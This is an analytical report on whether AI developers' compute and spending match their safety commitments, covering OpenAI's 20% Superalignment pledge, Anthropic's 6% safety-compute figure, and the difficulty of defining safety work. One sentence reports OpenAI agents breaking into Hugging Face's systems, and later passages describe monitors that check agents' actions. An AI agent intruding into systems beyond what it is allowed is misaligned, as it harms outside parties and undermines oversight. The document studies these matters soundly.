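# Do AI developers spend what their safety and sustainability commitments imply?

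## What would it mean for spending to match a commitment?

AI developers are the companies that build large AI models and sell access to them. Some, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), do little else, while Google, Microsoft and Meta also run older businesses. Most have made commitments about safety, and several have made them about the climate, because the data centres that run AI use a lot of electricity. A commitment here means any public statement by a company that it will do, spend or achieve something, whether or not it is legally binding. Critics and investors often test these commitments by asking how much money or computing power the company devotes to them.

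Spending is hard to compare with a commitment because companies' accounts record resources under headings that exist for other purposes. In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement that a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company's three main costs are running Claude for paying customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety is not one of these headings, so staff who test a new model for dangerous behaviour presumably fall under research and development, along with those who train it to be more capable. Computing costs appear under all three headings, and Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers.

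### Four kinds of commitment

How useful a company's accounts are depends on what it promised. Some commitments specify the resources to be spent. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI announced that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date" to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Compute is computing power, measured in chip-hours or money. Spending records can show whether a company kept such a promise, provided everyone agrees on the total and the period, but they can't show whether the research achieved anything.

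Other commitments describe a procedure. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, agreed with the White House to make sure their products were safe before public release, and to have both staff and outsiders red-team the models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour. A company with no testers and no compute for tests can hardly be keeping such a promise. But a large testing budget is only weak evidence that a company kept it, because the tests may have begun after the launch. Checking this requires dates and test reports. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies that eventually signed on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of the commitments. One indicator is whether the company advances AI safety research. A company earns that point if public documents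 show that it does, regardless of how much research it does.

An outcome commitment specifies a result but not how to achieve it. In 2021 Google set a goal of net-zero emissions by 2030, which means cutting most of its greenhouse gas emissions and removing as much from the air as it still emits. A company's accounts can give reason to doubt that it will meet such a goal. If its electricity use doubles and it buys no clean power, for example, it is probably not on course. But only emissions figures can show whether it met the goal, because a company can spend heavily and still miss it, or spend little and reach it because someone else paid to make the local grid cleaner.

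The last kind of commitment is conditional. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of companies undertook not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. This costs nothing until a model comes near a threshold, so a company that would stop and a company that would carry on may have identical accounts until then. In the meantime, spending can show at most whether a developer pays for the tests that would detect when a model crosses a threshold.

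### Resources and denominators

Money is the most familiar resource that an outsider might count. It divides into operating expenses, which are running costs such as salaries, rented computing and electricity, and capital expenditure (capex), which buys long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. A developer that rents its chips generally reports an operating expense straight away, while one that buys them reports capex first and then spreads the cost over several years as depreciation. Two companies doing the same work can therefore have quite different accounts.

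Compute and staff time avoid that difficulty but can give very different impressions of the same effort. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), Anthropic has pointed out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training very large models. A safety team may therefore make up a noticeable share of a company's researchers but use a tiny share of its chip-hours.

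A company also forgoes revenue when it delays or withholds a product. This lost income does not appear in its accounts, and any estimate rests on a guess about what the product would have earned. The Indian Express reported in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* that Anthropic's prospectus mentions a delay in training a powerful new model over security concerns. A delay like that might cost more than a year of safety salaries, or very little if the idle chips were used for paying customers in the meantime.

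The other side of the comparison is a company's core products, meaning the models, applications, cloud services and data centres from which it earns, or expects to earn, revenue. These include models still in training that the company expects to sell. The boundary between core products and safety work, meaning work that makes models less likely to cause harm, is disputable. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent prevents harm, but it also makes the chatbot easier to sell to customers such as banks. When Anthropic published figures on its own safety research in September 2026, it counted computing power as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A company that counted such computing power as safety work would report a higher safety figure for the same use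 of chips.

Calculating a developer's safety share requires deciding what counts as safety work and which total to divide it by. The share means little unless that total is stated. Larkfield, an invented developer, has operating expenses of $10 billion a year. It spends $6 billion of this on compute, with $4 billion going to research (experiments and model training) and $2 billion to serving customers. Its safety researchers use $240 million worth of compute.

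| Denominator | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4 billion | 6% |
| All compute | $6 billion | 4% |
| Total operating expenses | $10 billion | 2.4% |

These proportions are realistic. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in 2025 operating expenses, or 58%, on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's IPO filings* (Reuters). Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use of Claude.

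Larkfield could truthfully advertise 6%, even though safety's share of total expenses is 2.4%. The lower figure is a little unfair, because total expenses include salaries and the $240 million does not. If the safety staff cost another $60 million, the share rises to 3%. A harsher critic might add $20 billion of capex to the total, which would lower the share to 1%. But that would compare one year of safety work with data centres that will run for many years. If Larkfield owns its chips, it would also count some of them twice, as purchases and as depreciation.

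Growth can also reduce safety's share of compute even when safety researchers get more of it. If Larkfield doubles its research compute next year and gives its safety researchers 50% more, their share drops from 6% to 4.5%. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure more than doubled in a year, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Because of such growth, a promise of a fifth of the compute secured by a certain date is much smaller than a promise of a fifth of all future compute. Once total compute has quadrupled, the first promise covers only a twentieth of it.

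Secondhand reports can also omit what a percentage is a share of. Anthropic's published figure was about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in one week of July 2026, and 12% of the compute used for research that AI agents carried out. In a Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary gave this as 6 to 12% of the company's "computing resources", depending on the type of research, and described the purpose as safety monitoring. A reader could easily take that for a share of all compute, including the part that serves customers, which would imply considerably more safety work than Anthropic had claimed.

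### Decoupling

Organisation theorists use the term "decoupling" for the gap between what an organisation formally promises and what it does. In the classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguished an organisation's formal structure, a blueprint of departments, positions, programmes and policies, from its daily work. Earlier theories assumed that organisations adopt such structures because they coordinate work well. Meyer and Rowan proposed that organisations also adopt them because the public, the law and the professions come to expect certain departments and programmes. Having these gives an organisation legitimacy, which brings resources and improves its odds of survival, even if the departments contribute little to its output. They mention safety and environmental pollution as issues that lead organisations to add programmes and professions in this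 way.

When the expected structure gets in the way of efficient work, an organisation would work badly if it enforced every rule and lose support if it openly dropped them. Many therefore keep the structure but let the work depart from it, make their goals vague and avoid inspections that would expose the difference. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals treat patients and try to ignore information on cure rates. Outsiders often accept this because they too have reasons to assume good faith.

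Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where output is hard to judge, as in schools and research units, and less where customers and governments can inspect the product, as with a car. AI safety work seems closer to schooling than to carmaking, because a customer can tell within minutes whether a model writes good code but has no comparable way to tell how likely it is to cause a rare disaster.

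This account mostly concerns a gap between policy and practice, where an organisation adopts a rule and does not follow it. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argued that a gap between means and ends had become more common and did more damage. In this case the organisation follows the rule, but the connection between the rule and its intended result is weak or obscure. They add that monitoring and evaluating such activities often diverts resources from an organisation's core goals. Heavy spending can therefore be a symptom of a gap between means and ends.

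OpenAI's compute pledge could fail in either way. Its declared purpose was to solve, within four years, the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. The pledge would have a policy–practice gap if the researchers never received the chips, as half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024), and a means–ends gap if they received every chip but found no solution. A company with a net-zero target has a policy–practice gap if it signs no contracts for clean power. It has a means–ends gap if it buys renewable-energy certificates for all the electricity it uses, but gas plants still supply its data centres at night and total emissions are no lower than they would have been anyway. Good accounts would show that the chips or contracts were missing, but would reveal very little about the unsolved research problem or the gas plants.

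A gap of either sort is poor evidence of bad faith. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When parts of a company responded without coordinating with each other, the result was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. An AI developer's safety team could likewise lose its chips because an executive decided to take them away, or because a dozen managers each had a more urgent use for them.

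### Three tests

A claim that a company's spending does or does not match its commitment can be supported only if the promise is specific, someone measures the promised resource, and an outsider can check the result.

Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its goal and the evidence that would count as completing it. They found that the White House commitments were often worded too vaguely for that. A commitment that includes a number can still be unclear about what it covers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would pay 100% of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, but IBTimes UK reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* that the company was still exploring what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centres. Until it decides, the share of its electricity demand that the commitment covers is unknown.

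Measurement has only begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes compute allocation as one of three figures that would help the public follow AI development. The company's first figure for the share of compute for safety covers the week of 13 to 20 July. A single week may be atypical and can't show a trend. A series that kept the same definition of safety work would be much more useful, even if people still disputed the definition.

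Outside checking is the hardest to satisfy. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published, so a zero in their scores can mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero for protecting their model weights (the files that make up a trained model), but a company may have decent security reasons for not publishing those details. Giving outside evaluators access to internal information solves part of this problem. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the terms on which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that such details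 could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the removed material. Readers of such an assessment get an independent judgment, but they cannot check the evidence themselves.

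## What happened to OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power?

OpenAI's July 2023 pledge is the best-documented case of an AI developer promising a specific percentage of its resources to safety. OpenAI announced it along with a new team, Superalignment, led by cofounder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. At the time, developers usually had people compare a model's answers, then trained the model towards the ones they preferred. Leike expected this method to fail once models produced work too complicated for people to judge.

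The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, check that it could be trusted, and use it to work out how to align AI much smarter than people. About two weeks after the announcement, Leike told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that running an automated researcher at scale would take a huge amount of compute. He said more compute would also improve two other methods: using AI to help people check a model's work, and automatically examining the inside of a large model.

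### The wording

OpenAI described the pledge in two ways in its announcement. In the opening paragraph, it said it was starting a team and dedicating 20% of its compute "to this effort". Someone who read only that paragraph would assume that the new team, Superalignment, was going to get the compute. Further down, OpenAI dedicated the same 20% over the next four years to the broader problem of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people). It called the new team its main bet but expected many other teams to contribute.

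In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike told Daniel Filan that the compute would go "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence", which left unclear whether it was promised to his team or to the problem. He was clearer with Wiblin, saying that it was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", and that another team might use much of it to scale up methods that Superalignment had developed. He also defined the total, of which OpenAI had promised 20%, as everything the company had access to at that moment plus everything it had ordered. When one of Wiblin's listeners asked whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities by much more, Leike replied that the right comparison was with OpenAI's previous investment in alignment, and that the pledge raised this by a lot more than a factor of three.

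Other people left out most of these details when they described the pledge. Wiblin introduced the interview by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20% of its computational resources. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #14* described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post left out "to date", so its readers could think the total included chips that OpenAI would buy over the next four years. In May 2024, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) wrote in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that the company had pledged 20% of its computing resources to the team.

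### How much is 20%?

Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by mid-2023, and that it uses 100 units in the first year of the pledge, 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth. This assumed tripling is probably cautious. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports that the company's computing capacity, measured by electrical power, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Newer chips also do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* accounts for this and estimates growth of around fourfold a year.

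| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of four years' use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 units in total, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 units every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 20% of each year's use | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |
| *All of OpenAI's use* | *100* | *300* | *900* | *2,700* | *4,000* | *100%* |

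Much of the spread between readings comes from the word "compute". If it means a stock of chip-hours, OpenAI owes 20 units in total. If it means chips, a fifth of the 2023 chips should work on the problem every year, which is 20 units a year. Most people would take "20% of OpenAI's compute" to mean 20% of each year's use, but the words "to date" exclude that reading. It would require forty times as much compute as the smallest reading.

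Changing the assumptions doesn't close the gap. If use quadruples every year, a one-time allotment of 20 units comes to about 0.2% of the four-year total, and 20 units a year to about 0.9%. Leike's inclusion of purchase orders could raise the share, since OpenAI may have ordered far more chips than it was running. If it had secured 300 units rather than 100, the pledge would come to 1.5% of four years' use as a one-time allotment or 6% as a yearly one.

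The smallest reading of the promise also allows OpenAI to wait. In the fourth year, it could supply all 20 units with less than three days of its total computing. OpenAI had a respectable reason to start slowly. Leike told Wiblin in 2023 that no existing alignment method was really ready to run at scale, and a research team without one has little use for a fifth of a company's chips. But unless someone writes down when the chips are due, a schedule that suits the research looks the same in the first year as one that puts the promise off indefinitely.

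### The team's ten months

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024. Sutskever had just left, Leike resigned two days later, and the company reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. Leike then wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months and had sometimes struggled for compute. Leike, who ran the team, is the most senior witness to speak under his own name. But in these posts he did not give a figure for the shortage or accuse OpenAI of breaking the 20% pledge.

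Jeremy Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Fortune, 2024) reports more specific claims from half a dozen unnamed sources. They said that the team drew its compute from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and never got close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. According to the sources, researchers who needed more between budget meetings could request "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, reportedly delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was reportedly involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

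One source told Kahn that the team the pledge was supposed to benefit never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of it in the fourth.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five of them said that the team's access to chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its share. Another source said that the shortage had existed from the start, in July. The boardroom fight might have caused the shortage if it began in November, but a shortage dating from July suggests that OpenAI never planned for the pledge.

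The sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their vested equity, which OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back from former staff who criticised it. Some may also have resented the team's closure. Their evidence about the team's own budget is still fairly good, because they agreed with one another and Leike had publicly described the same shortage. They were less likely to know how much compute other teams were using on related problems.

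A more precise figure appeared in 2026. In April, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker*, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) described that day as a collection of doubts among people close to him. The figure comes from daily.dev's summary of the investigation, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which reports that Superalignment received only 1–2% of compute. daily.dev is a news aggregator for programmers, and its short summary gives neither the origin of the figure nor the total it is a percentage of. The magazine may also have spoken to some of Kahn's sources, so the two reports may not be independent.

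If the figure is right and refers to OpenAI's compute at the time, it equals 1 or 2 units in the first year of the example. The team would have received 20 units under a promise of 20 units a year, or 5 on an even schedule. But if the schedule left most of the compute to the fourth year, 1 or 2 units would have been on target, so the low figure alone can't show that OpenAI broke its promise. The refused requests are stronger evidence, because they suggest that the team had work ready for the chips and OpenAI chose to use them elsewhere.

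### OpenAI's reply

In a letter of 22 July 2024, five US senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (US Senate, 2024). If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating. The senators, too, left out the words "secured to date". They asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could easily answer yes without giving one.

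Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told US lawmakers in a letter that the company continued to uphold the commitment, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He described it as a commitment to devote at least 20% of the computing resources OpenAI "had secured" to AI safety over a multi-year period. He said OpenAI had always meant it for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. Altman repeated the commitment on X on 1 August, in a post reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024), but he wrote "at least 20% of the computing resources" and left out "secured", which, taken literally, promised far more than OpenAI had in 2023.

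Kwon had good grounds for saying that the compute was not for one team. OpenAI had written in the announcement that many teams would contribute, and Leike had told Wiblin the same long before the dispute. Salib and others who described the compute as belonging to Superalignment were claiming more than OpenAI had written.

His description of the purpose is much harder to defend. In 2023 OpenAI promised compute for aligning superintelligence, so it could count only work on that problem, whichever team did it. It said the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and disinformation. The 2024 description, "safety efforts across the company", would include those existing efforts, so OpenAI could count some compute that it would have used anyway.

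OpenAI will have kept its promise to the letter if other teams have used the compute for aligning superintelligence, or do so in the nine months before the four years end in July 2027. The wording did not oblige it to provide any particular amount by May 2024. But OpenAI had presented the compute as the means for a named team to solve the problem in four years. It then refused that team's requests, apparently without saying when more compute would come, and disbanded the team within a year. Leike had told Wiblin in 2023 that he was pretty confident of getting more compute, even beyond the 20%, if he had a good plan for using it, which would have been a reasonable expectation for anyone who took the announcement at face value.

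### The missing records

OpenAI almost certainly holds the records that would settle most of these questions. An inventory of its chips and purchase orders on 5 July 2023 would establish the total on which the 20% was based. The quarterly budgets and the log of flex requests would show what the Superalignment team asked for, what it got, and which projects received chips in the weeks when its requests were refused. Any internal plan for spreading the 20% over four years would show whether the company had intended to start slowly or had never set a schedule.

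Checking the claim about other teams would require a compute ledger, a record of every computing job with its user, purpose and chip-hours. An auditor could add up the jobs on aligning superintelligence and compare the sum with a fifth of the 2023 total. If the purpose were recorded only as "safety", the auditor would have to examine the projects themselves and would face the same disagreement as over Kwon's letter.

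OpenAI could have prevented most of the dispute by adding a few sentences to its July 2023 pledge. It could have stated the total in chip-hours on a named type of chip, because newer chips do more in an hour. It could also have said whether the total was a fixed quantity or a share of future compute. A fixed quantity is easier to promise and to check, while a share commits the company to an amount it cannot know in advance.

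The pledge needs to set a minimum for each year as well as an end date. If 5 of the 20 units had been due by July 2024, the team could have pointed to a missed instalment instead of complaining about obstacles in general terms. The pledge can commit the computing power to a team or to a purpose. A team is easier to audit, but it may not last, and Leike had good reason to want other teams to scale up its methods. If the pledge names a purpose, someone has to decide which projects count, and work that the company already pays for should be excluded.

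OpenAI also didn't appoint anyone to report on the compute, so what the public knows comes from resignation posts, leaks and a letter that senators requested. The head of alignment could have published the compute hours used every quarter. McGrew and Murati would have been poor choices because, by Kahn's account, they were involved in refusing the requests for compute.

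## How much computing power goes to safety work now?

The dispute over OpenAI's 20% was hard to settle because outsiders could not see how the company used its chips. Researchers have since estimated how several developers divide their compute, which helps show how large Anthropic's 6% is.

### Where a developer's compute goes

Developers use some of their compute for inference, or running finished models to answer customers' requests. Most of the rest is research compute. Part of this goes to final training runs, which produce the models that a company releases. The remainder goes to small experiments, synthetic data (training material written by existing models) and models that are never released. Companies' internal use of their models is harder to classify because it includes both research, such as using a coding agent to help build the next model, and other work, such as drafting sales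 emails.

Final training runs take a small part of what AI developers spend on research compute, though they attract most of the public attention. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that about 9.6% of it went to final runs for models it released, such as GPT-4.5. They repeated the estimate for two much smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their research computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research compute over a year, and 12.3% of the $216 million that Z.ai spent.

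For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took the total from the listing documents and estimated the cost of each final run from the amount of calculation it needed:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. A hypothetical run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and 25% utilisation, needs about 3.4 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $6.7 million. Denain and Wu considered utilisation from 15% to 35% and prices from $1.50 to $3. Across those ranges, the same run could cost between $3.6 million and $17 million.

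The estimate for MiniMax is particularly uncertain because about 40% of its training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%. All three percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations performed, because chips sit idle less often during them than during experiments.

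Even so, this pattern affects how a developer can free up compute for safety. If final runs used nearly all research compute, a developer could give its safety researchers more chips only by training a smaller model. When about nine-tenths goes to other research, it can cut some experiments instead, although it uses those experiments to decide what to put into the next model. Critics also need to be careful about whether they compare safety spending with all research compute or only with final training runs. If OpenAI had spent 6% of its 2024 research compute on safety, that would have been $300 million, or more than 60% of the cost of its final training runs.

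Customers have since taken a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference, after giving research a larger share in 2024. If final runs still took a tenth of research compute, they used about 5% of the total, other research used 45% and customers used 50%. The amount of research compute did not shrink, because the total grew so fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from 386,000 H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power) at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, so half of the later capacity is more than twice all of the earlier capacity.

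### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic published its 6% figure on 17 September 2026. According to Infobae, the safety work the company counted includes alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves).

According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic called the estimate conservative. The counting rule that Soni reported for Reuters supports this, because it excludes projects that advanced safety and capability equally. If those projects used, for example, another 4% of research compute in July, including them would have raised the estimate from 6% to 10%.

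But the rule doesn't keep every doubtful case out of the safety total. Testing whether a model can find security flaws in software measures a danger, but it also shows how useful the model will be to customers who want their software checked. Anthropic could reasonably call that safety work, even if a sceptic could reasonably class it as product testing. Estimating how much such cases raise the 6% would require a list of the projects and the compute each one used.

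Press accounts disagree about what a second number, 12%, measures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Infobae and Business Today take it as safety's share of the compute for research that AI carried out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that AI-driven research made up 12% of all research compute. The first reading is more likely to be right. Ghaffary's report also treated both numbers as safety's share, and Infobae stated this reading explicitly the day after Anthropic published, while the EconoTimes article appeared more than five weeks later.

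On that reading, AI agents used at most about half of research compute. Safety work took 12% of the compute agents used and 6% of research compute overall, and agents' safety work can't have used more than all safety work did. If agents used a quarter of research compute, their safety work would have used 3% of the total. The other 3% would have come from the remaining three-quarters, where safety's share would have been only 4%.

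So safety made up a larger share of the work that agents did than of other work. One possible reason is that large training runs, which use many chips but include little safety work, mostly fall outside the compute that Anthropic attributes to agents. Another is that its safety researchers hand more of their work to agents than their colleagues do. If the difference comes from training runs, safety's overall share would fall whenever Anthropic trained a larger model, even if safety researchers kept the same number of chips.

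### From research compute to all compute

Converting the 6% into a share of all of Anthropic's compute requires assuming how much of that compute goes to research. One option is to assume half, as at OpenAI in 2025. Tom's Hardware's estimate of at least 66% is closer in time and is for Anthropic itself, but it includes staff use of Claude for work other than AI research, so the research share could be somewhat lower.

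| Assumed research share of all compute | Basis | Safety research as a share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | A company that gives most of its chips to customers | 2.4% |
| 50% | Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI in 2025 | 3% |
| 66% | Tom's Hardware's estimate for Anthropic in early 2026 | 4% |
| 75% | A company that concentrates on research | 4.5% |

The most reasonable estimate is that 3% to 4% of computing power goes to safety research. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure averaged about $344 million a week in the first half of 2026, so at that share its safety research would have cost roughly $10 million to $14 million a week. The bill was rising quickly, so the figure for mid-July was probably higher.

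Anthropic's 3% may be more computing power than 20% of what OpenAI was running in 2023, the year of its pledge. Epoch AI's central estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025 is 1.19 million H100-equivalents, and 3% of that is about 36,000. OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2023 was about 103,000, and 20% of that is about 21,000. The 21,000 leaves out the chips OpenAI had on order, 20% of which it had also promised.

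### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's executives have described its use of compute in terms that are hard to compare with Anthropic's. In February 2026, ten current and former employees said the company had shifted resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT (The Irish Times, *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this, saying that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment".

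Chen's statement is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's even split for 2025. If all research took about half of OpenAI's compute, long-term research alone can't have taken most of it. He may have been talking only about research compute, or the split may have changed by February. In any case, long-term research isn't the same as safety work. It would include a project to make models reason better over several days, which might make them more dangerous.

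According to the same article, OpenAI researchers apply to senior executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that those who did not work on language models had often received too little to test their ideas, or nothing. Most of the teams that complained were not safety teams, such as those behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E. This makes it a little less likely that OpenAI's leaders had singled out the Superalignment team when they refused its requests in 2023 and 2024. They may refuse requests from any research team whose work doesn't help the main product soon enough, which would be just as bad for a safety team that needs chips.

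A more precise figure came in August 2026. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI began running a new monitoring system on its riskiest work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the system adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, and that OpenAI will not charge customers for it. A job that used 100 chip-hours now uses about 120, including its monitor. This 20% is unrelated to the 2023 pledge.

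How much monitoring adds to OpenAI's total compute use depends on how much of its work the system covers. Monitoring would add 2% if the riskiest work made up a tenth of all compute, and 10% if it made up half. The higher figure is about three times the 3% to 4% that Anthropic seems to devote to safety research. But monitoring is meant to catch bad behaviour by the models a company already has, while much alignment research aims to make future models less likely to behave badly.

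Anthropic also monitors its own agents. Mint reports that about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and that a monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about 21,000 out of a billion decisions. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of the most serious cases. All this must take a fair amount of compute, but Infobae's examples of safety work do not include monitoring, so Anthropic may have left it out of the 6%. If so, Anthropic uses more compute for safety in the broad sense than the estimates above show.

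### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

Epoch AI's estimates for Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) cover total capacity and do not separate out safety work. Google and Meta also use computing for large businesses that have little to do with chatbots. According to Epoch AI, Google told investors that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, and the other half is divided between DeepMind and uses such as recommending videos. In mid-2025 Meta was probably splitting its AI chips about evenly between advanced AI and recommendations, but it shifted towards advanced AI later that year. SpaceXAI's total is easier to estimate because most of its chips are in two data centres in Memphis, but it has since rented all of one to Anthropic.

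Even if a company disclosed exactly how many chips its safety researchers used, the safety share of its computing power would be uncertain, because its total is uncertain. For example, if each of the five developers gave its safety researchers 30,000 H100-equivalents, the share would depend on which estimate of that developer's total was used.

| Developer | Estimated capacity, December 2025 (90% range, H100-equivalents) | 30,000 as a share |
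|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.4–2.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.01–2.55 million | 1.2–3.0% |
| Anthropic | 0.84–1.72 million | 1.7–3.6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.61–1.64 million | 1.8–5.0% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55–0.70 million | 4.3–5.4% |

SpaceXAI would come first in this table simply because it is the smallest. Google could also choose which total to divide by. Epoch AI estimates that the parent company owned about five million H100-equivalents, and 30,000 is 0.6% of that. Dividing by the parent's chips would be unfair to DeepMind, since it has no say over how most of them are used. But DeepMind's own total is not public, so an outsider would have to calculate the share from an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two.

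### Why the figures can't be ranked

Safety's share of research compute can change a lot from week to week without any change of policy. Suppose a company's final training runs take a tenth of its research compute over a year, as at OpenAI in 2024, but all happen in one quarter. If research compute is steady, they take 40% of it during that quarter. If safety always gets 8% of whatever the final runs leave, its share is 4.8% in that quarter and 8% in the other three. A company that published figures for a week without final runs would look much better than an identical company that published figures for a week with them.

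OpenAI's 20% is also an increase in the cost of certain work, so it doesn't show how much the company was already spending on safety. A developer that had neglected monitoring could announce a large increase and still do less monitoring than one that had been doing it all along and had no increase to announce.

The definition of safety work may matter even more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a standard disclosure that would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This is stricter than Anthropic's rule, which presumably lets a project count as safety work when safety is the main benefit. A developer might use 4% of its research compute on work that helps only safety, 2% on work that helps mainly safety, 4% on work that helps safety and capability equally, and 90% on work that helps mainly capability.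 Its safety share would be 4% under Dean and Larsen's definition and 6% under Anthropic's. It could report 10% if it counted everything that helps safety at least as much as capability.

Dean and Larsen want to verify that companies have slowed down, so it makes sense for them to be strict. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, have the same aim and also argue that it is better to misclassify harmless work as capability research than to let a company hide capability research under another name. They concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. Using their definition to measure how much safety work a company does would give a figure that was too low, by an amount that varied between companies.

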